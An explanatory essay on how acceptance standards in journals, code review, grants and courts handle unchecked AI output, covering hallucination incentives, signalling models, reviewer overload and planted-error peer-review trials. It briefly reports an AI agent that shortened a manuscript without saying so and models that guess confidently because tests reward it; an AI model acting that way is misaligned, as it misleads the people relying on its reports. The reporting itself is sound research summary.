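# How weak acceptance standards let plausible but unchecked AI output through

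## What does it mean for an acceptance standard to favour unchecked work?

An acceptance standard is what work must satisfy in practice before an institution will publish it, add it to software, fund it or rely on it in a ruling. The standard includes both written rules and the habits of the people who decide. For example, a journal may require accurate references but have nobody who checks them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, put pressure on these standards because they can write a paper, program, proposal or legal brief in minutes, and people may submit it without checking it. *Unchecked output* means AI-generated text or code whose claims, references or behaviour the submitter has not verified. *Verification* means testing a claim against something outside the submission, such as the cited source, the data, a run of the program or a formal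 proof checker.

The claim that weak standards "favour" unchecked work can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence. Faulty work may get accepted, or it may get accepted more readily than sound work. The submitter may also benefit from skipping the checks, even if reviewers treat the resulting work worse.

### Who submits, who decides and who pays

Four kinds of institution face the problem in different forms.

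| Setting | Who submits | Who decides | What they examine | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences | Researchers | An editor or programme chair, with advice from outside reviewers | Whether the work is new, important and correct | Readers, and researchers who build on the result |
| Code review | Programmers, through a proposed change called a pull request | A maintainer, who may merge the change or close it | Whether the change works and suits the project | Users, and whoever has to repair the code later |
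| Grant assessment | Researchers and their institutions | A funder, usually with advice from a panel | Whether the plan is promising and the applicants can carry it out | The funder, and applicants who lost out |
| Court filings | Lawyers, and people who represent themselves | A judge | Whether the law and the facts support the argument | The client, the opposing party and the court |

In all four settings, the submitter saves the time that checking would take, and other people usually bear much of the consequences of any errors. The settings differ in how easy the work is to verify. A maintainer can run the code, and a judge's clerk can look up a cited case. A grant panel reads about work that nobody has done yet, so it can't check much of the proposal against anything outside it.

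In science, checking whether a paper is correct often takes more work than judging whether it is new or important. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that a reviewer can form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and significance from the abstract, a figure and some knowledge of the field. To judge whether the claims hold, the reviewer has to trace them back through evidence, methods and assumptions, some of which the author never wrote down. A paper's author sets out the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

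### Why fluent text can be false

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why a model trained this way writes grammatically but gets details wrong. Grammar and spelling follow recurring patterns, which a model can learn. A particular person's birthday may appear in the text once or not at all, and no pattern predicts it. The model still learns what a birthday looks like, so it can produce a wrong date in the right format. They prove, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

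Later training reduces such errors, but most of the usual tests encourage them by giving a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore outscores one that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly above GPT-5-mini on one set of factual questions, even though o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

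A reference in a paper or legal brief, like a birthday, is a one-off detail in a very regular format. For an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, and none got either right. Those models are now old, and they answered without searching the web, which current systems can do. The example still shows how a *fabricated reference*, a citation to a paper or case that does not exist, comes about without anyone intending to deceive.

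*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests, many of which asked for something impossible or non-existent. In 43% of the resulting fabrications, running the code would not expose the error, because it used real software packages and ran without trouble. The error was in a comment, a function name or the accompanying explanation, which described the code as doing something it could not do.

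*AI-written*, *unchecked* and *unsound* are separate properties. Unsound work contains an error that would change the decision if the people deciding knew of it. An unchecked paragraph may be correct in every detail, by luck or because the model is good, and people produced unsound papers long before they had AI. AI-written work can also go through stricter checks than most human work does. For *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), AI agents wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the analyses, but an automated check compared every reported number with the logged data. The project's checks caught two errors, one of them a draft in which an agent had shortened the manuscript without saying so. Counting AI-written or unsound submissions therefore does not measure how many were unchecked.

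### Getting through, and getting through more easily

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 are unsound. Reviewers accept 30% of the sound papers and 15% of the unsound ones. (These figures and those in the calculations below are hypothetical.) The journal publishes 270 sound papers and 15 unsound ones, so 5.3% of what it publishes is unsound. The *pass-through rate*, the share of faulty submissions that are accepted, is 15%.

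Now 500 more unsound papers arrive and the reviewers go on exactly as before. They accept 90 of the 600 unsound papers, and the unsound share of the journal rises to 90 in 360, or 25%. The reviewers have not become any laxer. But a reader who sees only the published papers cannot know that, because much worse reviewers could have produced the same journal from the original submissions:

| | Unsound papers accepted | Sound papers accepted | Unsound share of the journal | Pass-through rate | Acceptance ratio |
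|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original submissions | 15 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 5.3% | 15% | 0.5 |
| 500 more unsound submissions, same reviewers | 90 of 600 | 270 of 900 | 25% | 15% | 0.5 |
| Original submissions, much worse reviewers | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 25% | 90% | 3 |

The last column shows the *acceptance ratio*, which is the acceptance rate of unsound work divided by that of sound work. A standard favours unsound work only when this ratio is above 1. At 0.5, an unsound paper is half as likely to be accepted as a sound one, so the standard works against unsound work, however many unsound papers are published.

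The acceptance ratio, r, and the mix of submissions together determine what share of accepted papers are unsound. If a journal receives U unsound submissions and S sound ones, that share is rU / (rU + S). It does not depend on the overall acceptance rate, so a journal with room for only 285 papers cannot lower it by reducing both acceptance rates in the same proportion. From the larger pile of submissions, the journal would accept about 24% of sound papers and 12% of unsound ones, and a quarter of the papers it published would still be unsound.

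Bichler and Gopal (2026) use essentially this formula in *Certification under Cheap Generation* to model what a journal's approval is worth. They conclude that estimating how readily reviewers accept weak papers requires classifying the rejected papers too, because an audit of accepted papers alone doesn't show how many weak and sound papers were submitted. An audit that finds many faulty papers in a journal therefore shows that the journal accepts faulty work, but not whether it favours it.

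Economic models of peer review tend to assume that reviewers don't favour flawed papers. In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, Fourie (2026) assumes that an automated screen never passes bad papers at a higher rate than good ones. In the running example, it passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Bichler and Gopal likewise cap the ratio of the acceptance rate for flawed papers to the rate for good papers at 1. That is a fair assumption about reviewers who are merely careless, since a reviewer who decided by coin toss would accept both kinds at the same rate, giving a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio can exceed 1 only if reviewers respond favourably to something that is more common in flawed papers.

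The most obvious way a standard could favour unchecked work is by rewarding a *surface signal*, a feature that is quick to see, such as polish, length or formatting, and that reviewers use as a stand-in for quality. Bichler and Gopal model a related case, in which some papers are valid but trivial. If reviewers reward polish, and the trivial papers are more polished than the genuine ones, then polish raises the trivial papers' relative chance of acceptance. In one of their numerical examples, this effect is only about half of one per cent, so trivial papers would be more likely to be accepted than genuine ones only if reviewers almost never recognised them as trivial.

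A ratio close to 1 seems plausible, though. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which autonomous AI agents produced hundreds of studies and founded their own journal. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 drafts whose flaws had been corrected. If a draft without a flag counts as accepted, 5 flawed drafts and 6 corrected ones got through, a ratio of 0.83. With so few drafts, the true ratio could easily be above or below 1.

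### When skipping the checks pays

A standard can have a ratio well below 1 and still reward people who do not check their work. Suppose a careful author spends 100 hours on a paper, including checks, and reviewers accept 30% of such papers. A careless author spends 10 hours on each paper, checks nothing, and gets 10% of them accepted, so each unchecked paper is a third as likely to be accepted. But in 100 hours the careless author produces ten papers and can expect one acceptance, more than three times the 0.3 that the careful author can expect from one paper.

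An acceptance standard favours unchecked work when skipping the checks cuts the acceptance rate by a smaller factor than it cuts the hours. Here the rate falls to a third while the hours fall to a tenth. For the two authors to get the same number of acceptances per hour, reviewers would have to accept only 3% of unchecked papers, a tenth of the rate for checked ones. The calculation assumes that authors care only about the number of acceptances, that submitting is free and that rejection doesn't harm an author's reputation. The result may change if any of these assumptions is wrong, and evidence is needed to show whether real submitters behave this way.

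In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) give an evolutionary version of the argument. They simulate 100 honest laboratories, each testing hypotheses with its own level of effort. One in ten hypotheses is true. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and laboratories earn credit by publishing. At the end of each round, an old laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory with a lot of credit, with occasional small changes. Over time, effort falls and the share of false findings in the literature rises. This occurs without any laboratory deciding to cut corners, because those that happen to put in less effort publish more, so more new laboratories copy them.

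The model's equations show how large the advantage is. Suppose two laboratories both detect 80% of true effects, and one in ten of the hypotheses they test is true. The careful laboratory puts in an effort of 75 on a scale from 1 to 100, starts a study in 62.5% of rounds and gets a false positive from 5% of false hypotheses. The careless one puts in 15, starts a study in 76.5% of rounds and gets a false positive from 20% of false hypotheses. The careful laboratory gets a publishable result from 12.5% of its studies, and the careless one from 26%. Over time the careless laboratory publishes about two and a half times as much, and about 69% of its findings are false, compared with 36% of the careful laboratory's.

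Only a small part of that advantage comes from speed. Most of it comes from the rule that journals publish positive results whether or not they are true, which amounts to an acceptance ratio of 1 for the results they receive. In this model the careless study also has the better chance of publication, unlike in the case of the two authors above, where each unchecked paper does worse. The result depends on the assumption that negative findings never get published. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) later asked, in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, how common or prestigious negative findings would have to be to slow the decline. Smaldino and McElreath argue that stricter journals alone would not remove the problem, because the incentive to game the standard lasts as long as careers depend on publication.

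The main result has held up. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and again saw effort fall and false discoveries multiply. They also found a bug in the original program. Laboratories always used the starting value for their tendency to repeat other people's studies, instead of their own value, which distorted one of the original paper's figures. The conclusions held after the correction, so that paper was not unsound in the sense used here. But the bug went uncorrected for about seven years, even though people wrote the code and a peer-reviewed journal published the results. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have caught it.

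An acceptance standard can favour unchecked work even when researchers aren't careless and the AI isn't faulty. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) assume an AI that saves time and adds no errors. Researchers in their model look for a promising project, do the work that publication requires, and then choose how much longer to spend improving the paper. They stop when another hour on it would gain them less than an hour on the next project. If AI speeds up the search for projects or the required writing, an hour on the next project becomes worth more, so researchers refine each paper less. Refinement is broader than verification, since it includes follow-up experiments and better prose, but checking is the kind of work researchers would cut.

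Their exception, which matters as much as the rule, is that researchers refine more thoroughly when AI speeds up the refining itself. The same applies to the two authors above. If AI cut the time for a fully checked paper from 100 hours to 20, and reviewers accepted it just as often, the careful author could expect 1.5 acceptances in 100 hours, compared with 1.0 for the careless author. The two would be equal at 30 hours per checked paper.

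## Why does cheap writing make careful checking rarer?

When a paper takes weeks to write, an editor can infer before anyone checks it that the author thought the work was worth the time. Economists call this a *costly signal*. It helps the people deciding only as long as it is harder to produce for submitters with weak work than for those with good work. If AI makes writing easy for everyone, editors and reviewers lose a way of choosing which submissions deserve a close look, just as submissions multiply.

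Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the idea for employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant is. In the paper's main example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit of it costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger ones only 0.5. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worth it for stronger workers, who spend 0.75 on the education, but not for weaker workers, who would have to spend 1.5. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups perfectly.

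Suppose a new technology cuts both costs by 90%. The weaker workers can now reach 1.5 units for 0.15, so everyone gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it. To sort the groups again, the employer would have to require between 10 and 20 units. If the technology also removes the difference in cost between the groups, the employer cannot sort them with any requirement. When writing becomes easier, a journal can likewise ask for longer papers with more experiments, but those papers take more time to read.

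### Polish no longer marks out good work

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the largest study of how AI has affected this signal in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three repositories between January 2018 and June 2024. To identify AI-assisted papers, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then looked for the same word patterns in later abstracts. They compared authors' output before and after their first AI-assisted paper with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI. Output rose by 36% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law). Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, up to 89% on bioRxiv, probably because AI saves more time for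 people writing in a second language.

The same study found that among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose (longer sentences and longer words) were more likely to appear in a journal or conference by June 2024. AI-assisted papers were less likely to appear if their prose was more complex. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference.

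This result is limited evidence, because publication and review scores both reflect reviewers' opinions of a paper, and reviewers can misjudge whether it is sound. They may also have recognised AI prose and disliked it. Either way, they did not reward complex AI-assisted writing, so the result is no evidence that journals favour it. It does mean that an editor who uses prose quality to choose papers for careful review will choose badly when many of them are AI-assisted.

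The rise in output is also less certain than the large dataset makes it seem. Detection from abstracts misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text, and it can't show which co-author used AI. Researchers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and an author with several papers to finish has a good reason to start using it then. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not established cause and effect. Their data also end before the arrival of reasoning models, which can do much more of the research than just the write-up.

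The signal's breakdown is easier to see in job applications, because the platform that hosts them records how long people spend writing. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 61,000 small programming jobs on Freelancer.com and the 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how well it fitted the particular job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less, on jobs where the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value these proposals, because the same worker wrote a better-fitting one when spending longer on it, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

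In the last months of the data, from late March 2024, a better proposal was worth only $14.85, and the score no longer predicted who would do the job well. Time spent still predicted this, but employers can't see it. Proposals from the platform's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and among these, people who had spent less time got higher scores. Differences between proposals had become much less informative, even though scores varied more than before.

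To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the written signal completely. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real market had not gone that far, because employers still paid something extra for a good proposal. But the simulation shows how a selection process can get worse even when the people in charge are as careful as before.

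### Who gets checked when attention is scarce

A reader who can't judge a paper by its prose can still check it, or go by the author's name. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models that choice. Each author has a reputation between 0 and 1, which is the probability that one of their papers is correct. A reader gains V by using a correct result and loses D by using a wrong one, and has three options for each paper:

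- Ignore it, and gain nothing.
- Trust it without checking. For an author with reputation ρ, this is worth ρV − (1 − ρ)D on average.
- Verify it at a cost c, and use it only if it is correct. This is worth ρV − c.

Checking a paper is better than ignoring it when ρ is at least c/V, because below that the paper is too unlikely to be correct to justify the effort. Checking is better than trusting the paper when ρ is below 1 − c/D, because above that an error is too unlikely. So readers verify only papers by authors with middling reputations. The same rule describes a journal that desk-rejects papers by unknown authors, sends those by middling authors to referees, and accepts those by famous authors without review.

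Suppose V = 1 and D = 2, so a wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. If checking takes effort worth 0.2 on the same scale, readers check authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9. If the effort rises to 0.5, they check only those between 0.5 and 0.75. At 2/3, they check no one, trusting everyone with a reputation above 2/3 and ignoring everyone below.

When papers become easier to write, the attention used to check each one becomes more valuable, even if a check takes as long as before. Let c be the value of that attention. When referees have time for every paper, c is zero because checking one paper doesn't stop them from checking another. When authors write four times as many papers and the referees' hours stay the same, c rises because each check means leaving some other paper unchecked. Checking is then worth it only for the papers where it matters most.

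The table shows this with the settings from Kuhle's illustration, where reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and authors gain as much from having a paper used as from having written it. The last three columns are calculated from the model's equations, with a paper counted as accepted if readers use it.

| Fall in the cost of writing, from the point where readers can just check everything | Cost of a check | Reputations that readers verify | Share of papers verified | Share of used results that are wrong | Acceptance ratio |
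|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | All | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 28% | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 73% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 73% | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 29% | 8% | 0.13 |
| Almost 100% | 2/3 | Almost none | Almost 0% | 17% | 0.28 |

Readers check the same number of papers in every row, but the number they don't check changes. Even when writing is free, the acceptance ratio stays well below 1, so the standard still works against unsound papers. But one in six of the results readers use is wrong, and readers never use about 29% of the correct papers because their authors aren't well enough known.

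The ratio stays that low because the model assumes that reputation exactly matches accuracy. An author with a reputation of 0.9 is correct nine times in ten, however easy writing becomes. This is the assumption most open to doubt, because authors earned their reputations before AI, and an author whose papers nobody checks has less reason to go on checking them. Kuhle leaves out this weaker incentive. If established authors did check less, readers would go on trusting them for some time, and more errors would get through than the table shows.

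Some evidence suggests that people do fall back on reputation. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), in which referees judged one paper under different names. When the only name on it was a Nobel prizewinner's, 23% wanted to reject it, compared with 48% when it carried no name and 65% when the only name was that of the prizewinner's junior co-author. This shows that names sway referees, but not that names matter more when referees are busy. The Freelancer.com data come closer to showing that. As the value of a good proposal fell, the value of a reputation score one standard deviation higher rose from about $28 to $46. Some of the rise may come from the platform listing applicants with high scores first, which matters more when the list is longer. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after, and the share that employers considered fell by about 14 percentage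 points.

Reputation was a poor substitute there, though. Galdin and Silbert estimate that past ratings and everything else employers could see about a worker, apart from the bid and the proposal, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. If scientific reputations were equally uninformative, Kuhle's readers would make far more mistakes. Kusumegi and colleagues also worry about fairness, because the researchers whom AI helped most with their English could lose what they gained if editors start to rely on pedigree and affiliation.

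Kuhle's result reverses if AI cuts the time per check by a larger proportion than it cuts the cost of writing. The width of the verified band depends on the available attention multiplied by the cost of writing and divided by the time per check, so under this condition readers check more papers than before, including papers by unknown authors. In one of Kuhle's examples, the cost of writing halves while the time per check falls to a quarter, and readers go from checking some papers to checking all of them. If the cost of writing halved but the time per check fell by only 40%, the band would still shrink. Handing the whole judgement to an AI referee differs from speeding up checks, because in Kuhle's model an AI referee that favours papers agreeing with its own answers rejects the ones that could correct it.

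### Are reviewers keeping up?

The model assumes that the attention available for checking stays fixed while the number of papers grows. *Is Growth Always Good News* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, a common submission system, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after 17% growth the year before. In 2025, submissions grew by about 20% at Elsevier, to more than 4.2 million, and by more than 30% at Springer Nature, to 3.1 million. Over much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by only 4% to 6% a year. None of these figures separates AI-assisted papers from the rest, so they don't show how much of the growth is due to AI or how much of it is unchecked. In one survey, 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

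The supply of reviews has grown much more slowly, if at all. *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), from the standards body NISO, summarises eight years of ScholarOne data. Since 2018 the pool of reviewers has grown by 54% and the number of invitations to review has more than doubled, but the share of invitations that reviewers accept fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Editors got 43 acceptances for every 100 invitations they sent in 2018. If they now send a little over 200, they get about 44 or 45. This calculation is rough because the periods don't match exactly, but it suggests that a pool of reviewers about 50% larger is doing roughly the same number of reviews. Kuhle's assumption about the number of reviews therefore looks close to the truth.

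AI can't have started this decline, which began long before ChatGPT. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. A lack of willing reviewers is also only part of the cause. Silverchair (2026), the company that runs ScholarOne, reports that editors rely most on the ways of finding reviewers that work worst, and that reviewers are most likely to accept when they already have a relationship with the person asking. Editors now send 4.5 invitations for each review they secure, almost twice as many as in 2018. For every 100 invitations, they spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never answer. Choosing whom to invite more carefully could recover some of that time without new technology. Overall, Silverchair concludes that peer review is "by most measures, still working".

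The number of reviews is also a poor measure of how much checking goes on, since reviewers may read less carefully as requests pile up. In the model in *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026), AI increases the number of reviewers because it can write a plausible report for someone who hasn't evaluated the paper.

### Why a perfect editor doesn't solve the problem

In Kuhle's model, readers fall behind because there are too many papers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) shows that checking can suffer even if the number of researchers stays the same and the editor always chooses the best policy.

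Researchers in this model know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a submission's *scope*, meaning how broad and ambitious it is. The editor decides how deeply reviewers should examine work of each scope, and wants to establish as much verified knowledge as possible with their limited time. Ideally, the strongest work would get the most productive use of that time. But researchers benefit when reviewers confirm a contribution, so they all want deep review, and those with weak work are tempted to present it as an ambitious project.

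That researcher will resist the temptation only if the extra scope costs more to produce than the deeper review is worth. Suppose deeper review is worth 6 to the weak researcher and the extra scope costs 8. (These numbers are hypothetical.) The weak researcher submits a modest paper. If AI halves the cost of scope to 4, it now pays to imitate the strong researcher, and the editor has two ways to prevent it:

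- Ask for much more scope from anyone who wants the deeper review. This is the employer who has to demand ten times as much education, except that reviewers must now work through all the extra material.
- Make the deeper review less attractive, by giving ambitious papers less scrutiny than they deserve and modest papers more. Reviewers then spend hours on weak work that would have done more good elsewhere.

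Achim proves that as technology improves, an editor with any fixed budget of reviewer time eventually can't both keep the reward for imitation at its original size and verify something of value in the strong work. The editor has to compromise. Once technology passes a certain point, even the best compromise establishes no more knowledge than the same hours did before, and usually less if the editor still finds it worthwhile to treat strong and weak work differently.

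Reviewers then make the loss bigger. They volunteer time according to how much good they expect it to do, so when they can verify less in an hour, they offer fewer hours. If 10% more reviewing would produce 5% more verified knowledge, and the burden on reviewers grows with the square of the hours they work, this drop in hours makes the loss a third larger.

If the editor could see quality directly, making research easier to produce would increase verified knowledge, or at least not reduce it. The damage in this model therefore comes from hidden quality, and anything that reveals quality before review or makes verification quicker helps. The decline can also level off if the editor stops trying to tell researchers apart and treats them all alike. Society isn't necessarily worse off with less verified knowledge, since the research also takes fewer resources to produce.

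Surveys give some support to the assumption that reviewers care about a paper's expected contribution, which is among the main reasons they give for accepting an invitation, although experiments show that money and social recognition also motivate them. The assumption that AI leaves the effort of reviewing unchanged already looks doubtful, because 53% of the reviewers in Silverchair's survey use AI for reviewing tasks. The decline Achim describes could be delayed or avoided if AI helps reviewers verify claims, but the assumption may be accurate enough if AI only helps them write reports.

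The theory's hardest assumption to accept is that authors want deep scrutiny. Many would be happy to be accepted without any, particularly those who haven't checked their work. The theory also doesn't provide a way to tell whether journals have passed the point at which the decline begins. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of prose, not the scope of projects, so the reversal they found is only indirect evidence that scope is losing its value as a signal.

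### When overload makes reviews less reliable

Kuhle assumes that a check always finds the error. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) ask what happens if reviews get worse.

The model starts from the fact that authors choose where to send their work. An elite journal has room for a fixed share of the papers in its field, and each author has a rough idea of how good their paper is. Submitting has a downside, mainly the delay if the journal rejects the paper, and publication brings a reward. If the reward is five times as large as the downside, it makes sense to submit whenever the chance of acceptance is above 20%. Authors who expect worse odds don't submit, so much of the filtering happens before the journal sees any papers, and reviewers have fewer to reject.

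That filter depends on accurate reviews. Suppose an author doesn't submit a mediocre paper because it has only a 10% chance of acceptance when reviewers are reliable. If scores are partly luck and the chance rises to 25%, the author submits, and so do many others like them. Editors then have to ask their best reviewers to do more or invite people who know the subject less well, so reviews become less reliable and attract even more mediocre papers. This feedback amplifies any outside increase in submissions. It also makes a temporary surge last longer, because the worse reviews keep attracting papers after the original cause has gone.

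When several journals compete, authors can submit a rejected paper to another one. Noisy reviews make this more likely, since an author who blames a rejection on bad luck has good reason to try again. The journals also share reviewers. Each journal gets the full benefit of a review but bears only part of the burden of taking up the reviewer's time, so Bergstrom and Gross argue that journals will desk-reject fewer papers than would be best for them collectively. In their model of a single journal, sensible desk rejection leaves authors, readers and reviewers better off. Silverchair reports that desk rejections are rising along with submissions, which suggests that editors are already relying on them, though it doesn't show how well they choose which papers to reject.

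Bergstrom and Gross had in mind the growing career rewards for publishing in top journals, and their model doesn't include AI. But only the ratio of the reward to the burden of submitting matters, so halving the burden has the same effect as doubling the reward. AI can reduce the part of the burden that comes from preparing and reformatting a paper, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a decision. The model also gives every author one finished paper of fixed quality, so it leaves out the extra papers that AI makes possible and the choice of whether to check them.

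The feedback loop depends on reviews becoming noisier as the reviewing load grows, which Bergstrom and Gross assume rather than measure. The assumption is plausible, and the falling acceptance of review invitations fits it, but an editor who has to ask twice as many people doesn't necessarily end up with worse reviewers. To test it, someone would have to send comparable papers to reviewers in quiet and busy periods and compare the accuracy of their judgements. Even if reviewers are less accurate in busy periods, noise alone would push the acceptance ratio only towards 1, not above it.

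## What do human reviewers check, and what do they miss?

Reviewers were already missing most errors in the 1990s, so overload is not the only reason errors get through peer review. The evidence comes mainly from medical journals, where researchers planted errors in manuscripts, sent them to reviewers and counted how many errors the reviewers reported. The trials described here all took place before chatbots existed and used manuscripts written by people. They provide a baseline for human reviewing, but it may not apply to AI-written papers.

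### Two or three errors out of nine

In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and received 221 reports. The average report mentioned two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

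The trial tested whether reviewers did better if they didn't know who the authors were, or if they had to sign their reports. Neither affected the number of errors they found. One of the five groups received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing that it was part of a study, and performed much like the rest. That is some reassurance about later trials, in which the reviewers knew they were being studied.

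The largest of those later trials took place at the BMJ, a leading medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited about 600 reviewers and sent them three papers during the study. Each paper described a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work, a subject that reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow. The researchers took three published papers, removed the authors' names and planted nine major and five minor errors in each, enough that reviewers should have recommended rejection.

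A later analysis of the same trial found that reviewers caught, on average, 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*). They did no better on the minor errors, finding about one of the five in each paper (Houghton, 2022, *Keep calm and carry on*).

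Between the first and second papers, some of the reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others received a self-taught package. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the self-taught group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for reviewers without training. About six months later, on the third paper, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Most of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined this trial with three others that tested training, mentoring or feedback from editors, and found no effect on the quality of reports. The results varied so much between trials that a modest benefit remains possible.

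Training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third paper, the figures were 91% and 74%, so this effect lasted even though the gain in errors found had faded. For a journal trying to keep out unsound papers, it seems a large improvement to cut the share of reviewers who would let one through from about a quarter to less than a tenth.

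But every paper in the trial was bad, so the figures would have been the same if reviewers had simply become harsher. If they had also become two-thirds less likely to accept a sound paper, the same proportion of the journal's published papers would have been unsound as before. A trial like this one can show how often reviewers would accept a faulty paper, but to find out whether their judgement had improved, the researchers would also have had to send out sound versions.

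### When one fatal flaw is enough

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was sent a BMJ paper to review without knowing that it contained eight planted errors as part of an experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. Her review listed three fatal flaws and offered more detail if the editors wanted it, but they never asked. She would have scored at most three out of eight in a count of planted errors, even though she had given the editors all they needed to reject the paper. Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers did the same. She objects to treating peer review as a hunt for errors because she sees its real work as interpretation and judgement.

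Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. If so, the average of two or three errors found understates how many reviewers can detect.

Schroter and colleagues found, however, that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who did not. If early stopping were the main explanation, they should have reported fewer, since only they had found a reason to stop. The other reviewers, who thought the paper publishable or worth revising, had good reason to list everything they had noticed. Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. In each of the three papers, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the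 others.

Early stopping can't explain why the reviewers who would have let the paper through missed so much. It may even hide part of the difference between them and the reviewers who recommended rejection, some of whom probably saw errors they didn't list.

A study in *JAMA* by Callaham and colleagues (1998) counts against another possible explanation, that some people are harsh and so both complain more and reject more. They compared reviewers' records with the number of flaws the reviewers found in an invented manuscript. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a poor predictor of how many flaws they found. Editors' ratings of their reviews were a better predictor, since highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. A journal therefore can't identify its most careful reviewers by looking for those who reject most often.

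Greenhalgh's objection does show that the number of errors reviewers find is the wrong measure of whether a bad paper would get through. Their recommendations are a better measure. On the BMJ trial's first paper, 70% of the reviewers who later completed another review recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out. So three or four in ten reviewers would have let a paper with nine major errors go forward, if only for revision.

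Most journals ask more than one person to review a paper. Suppose two reviewers each have an independent 70% chance of recommending that a bad paper be rejected. Both will recommend rejection 49% of the time, neither will 9% of the time, and they will disagree the other 42% of the time, leaving the decision to the editor. An editor who takes any recommendation to reject seriously would catch most papers this bad.

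Reviewers are more likely to miss the problem when a paper has only one major error. A reviewer who finds an average of 2.58 errors out of nine has a 29% chance of finding any given one. At that rate, there is a 49% chance that at least one of two independent reviewers notices the error, and a 64% chance with three. The real chance could be higher, because reviewers who stopped early left out errors they had seen. It could also be lower. Reviewers who dropped out of the BMJ trial had found fewer errors in the first paper than those who stayed (2.11 compared with 2.67), which suggests that keen volunteers do better than reviewers in general. The chance also depends on the kind of error, since some are much harder to notice than others.

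### A positive result makes the same errors harder to see

When reviewers miss errors, their standard favours unsound work only if they also like something that is more common in unsound papers. Positive results may be one example.

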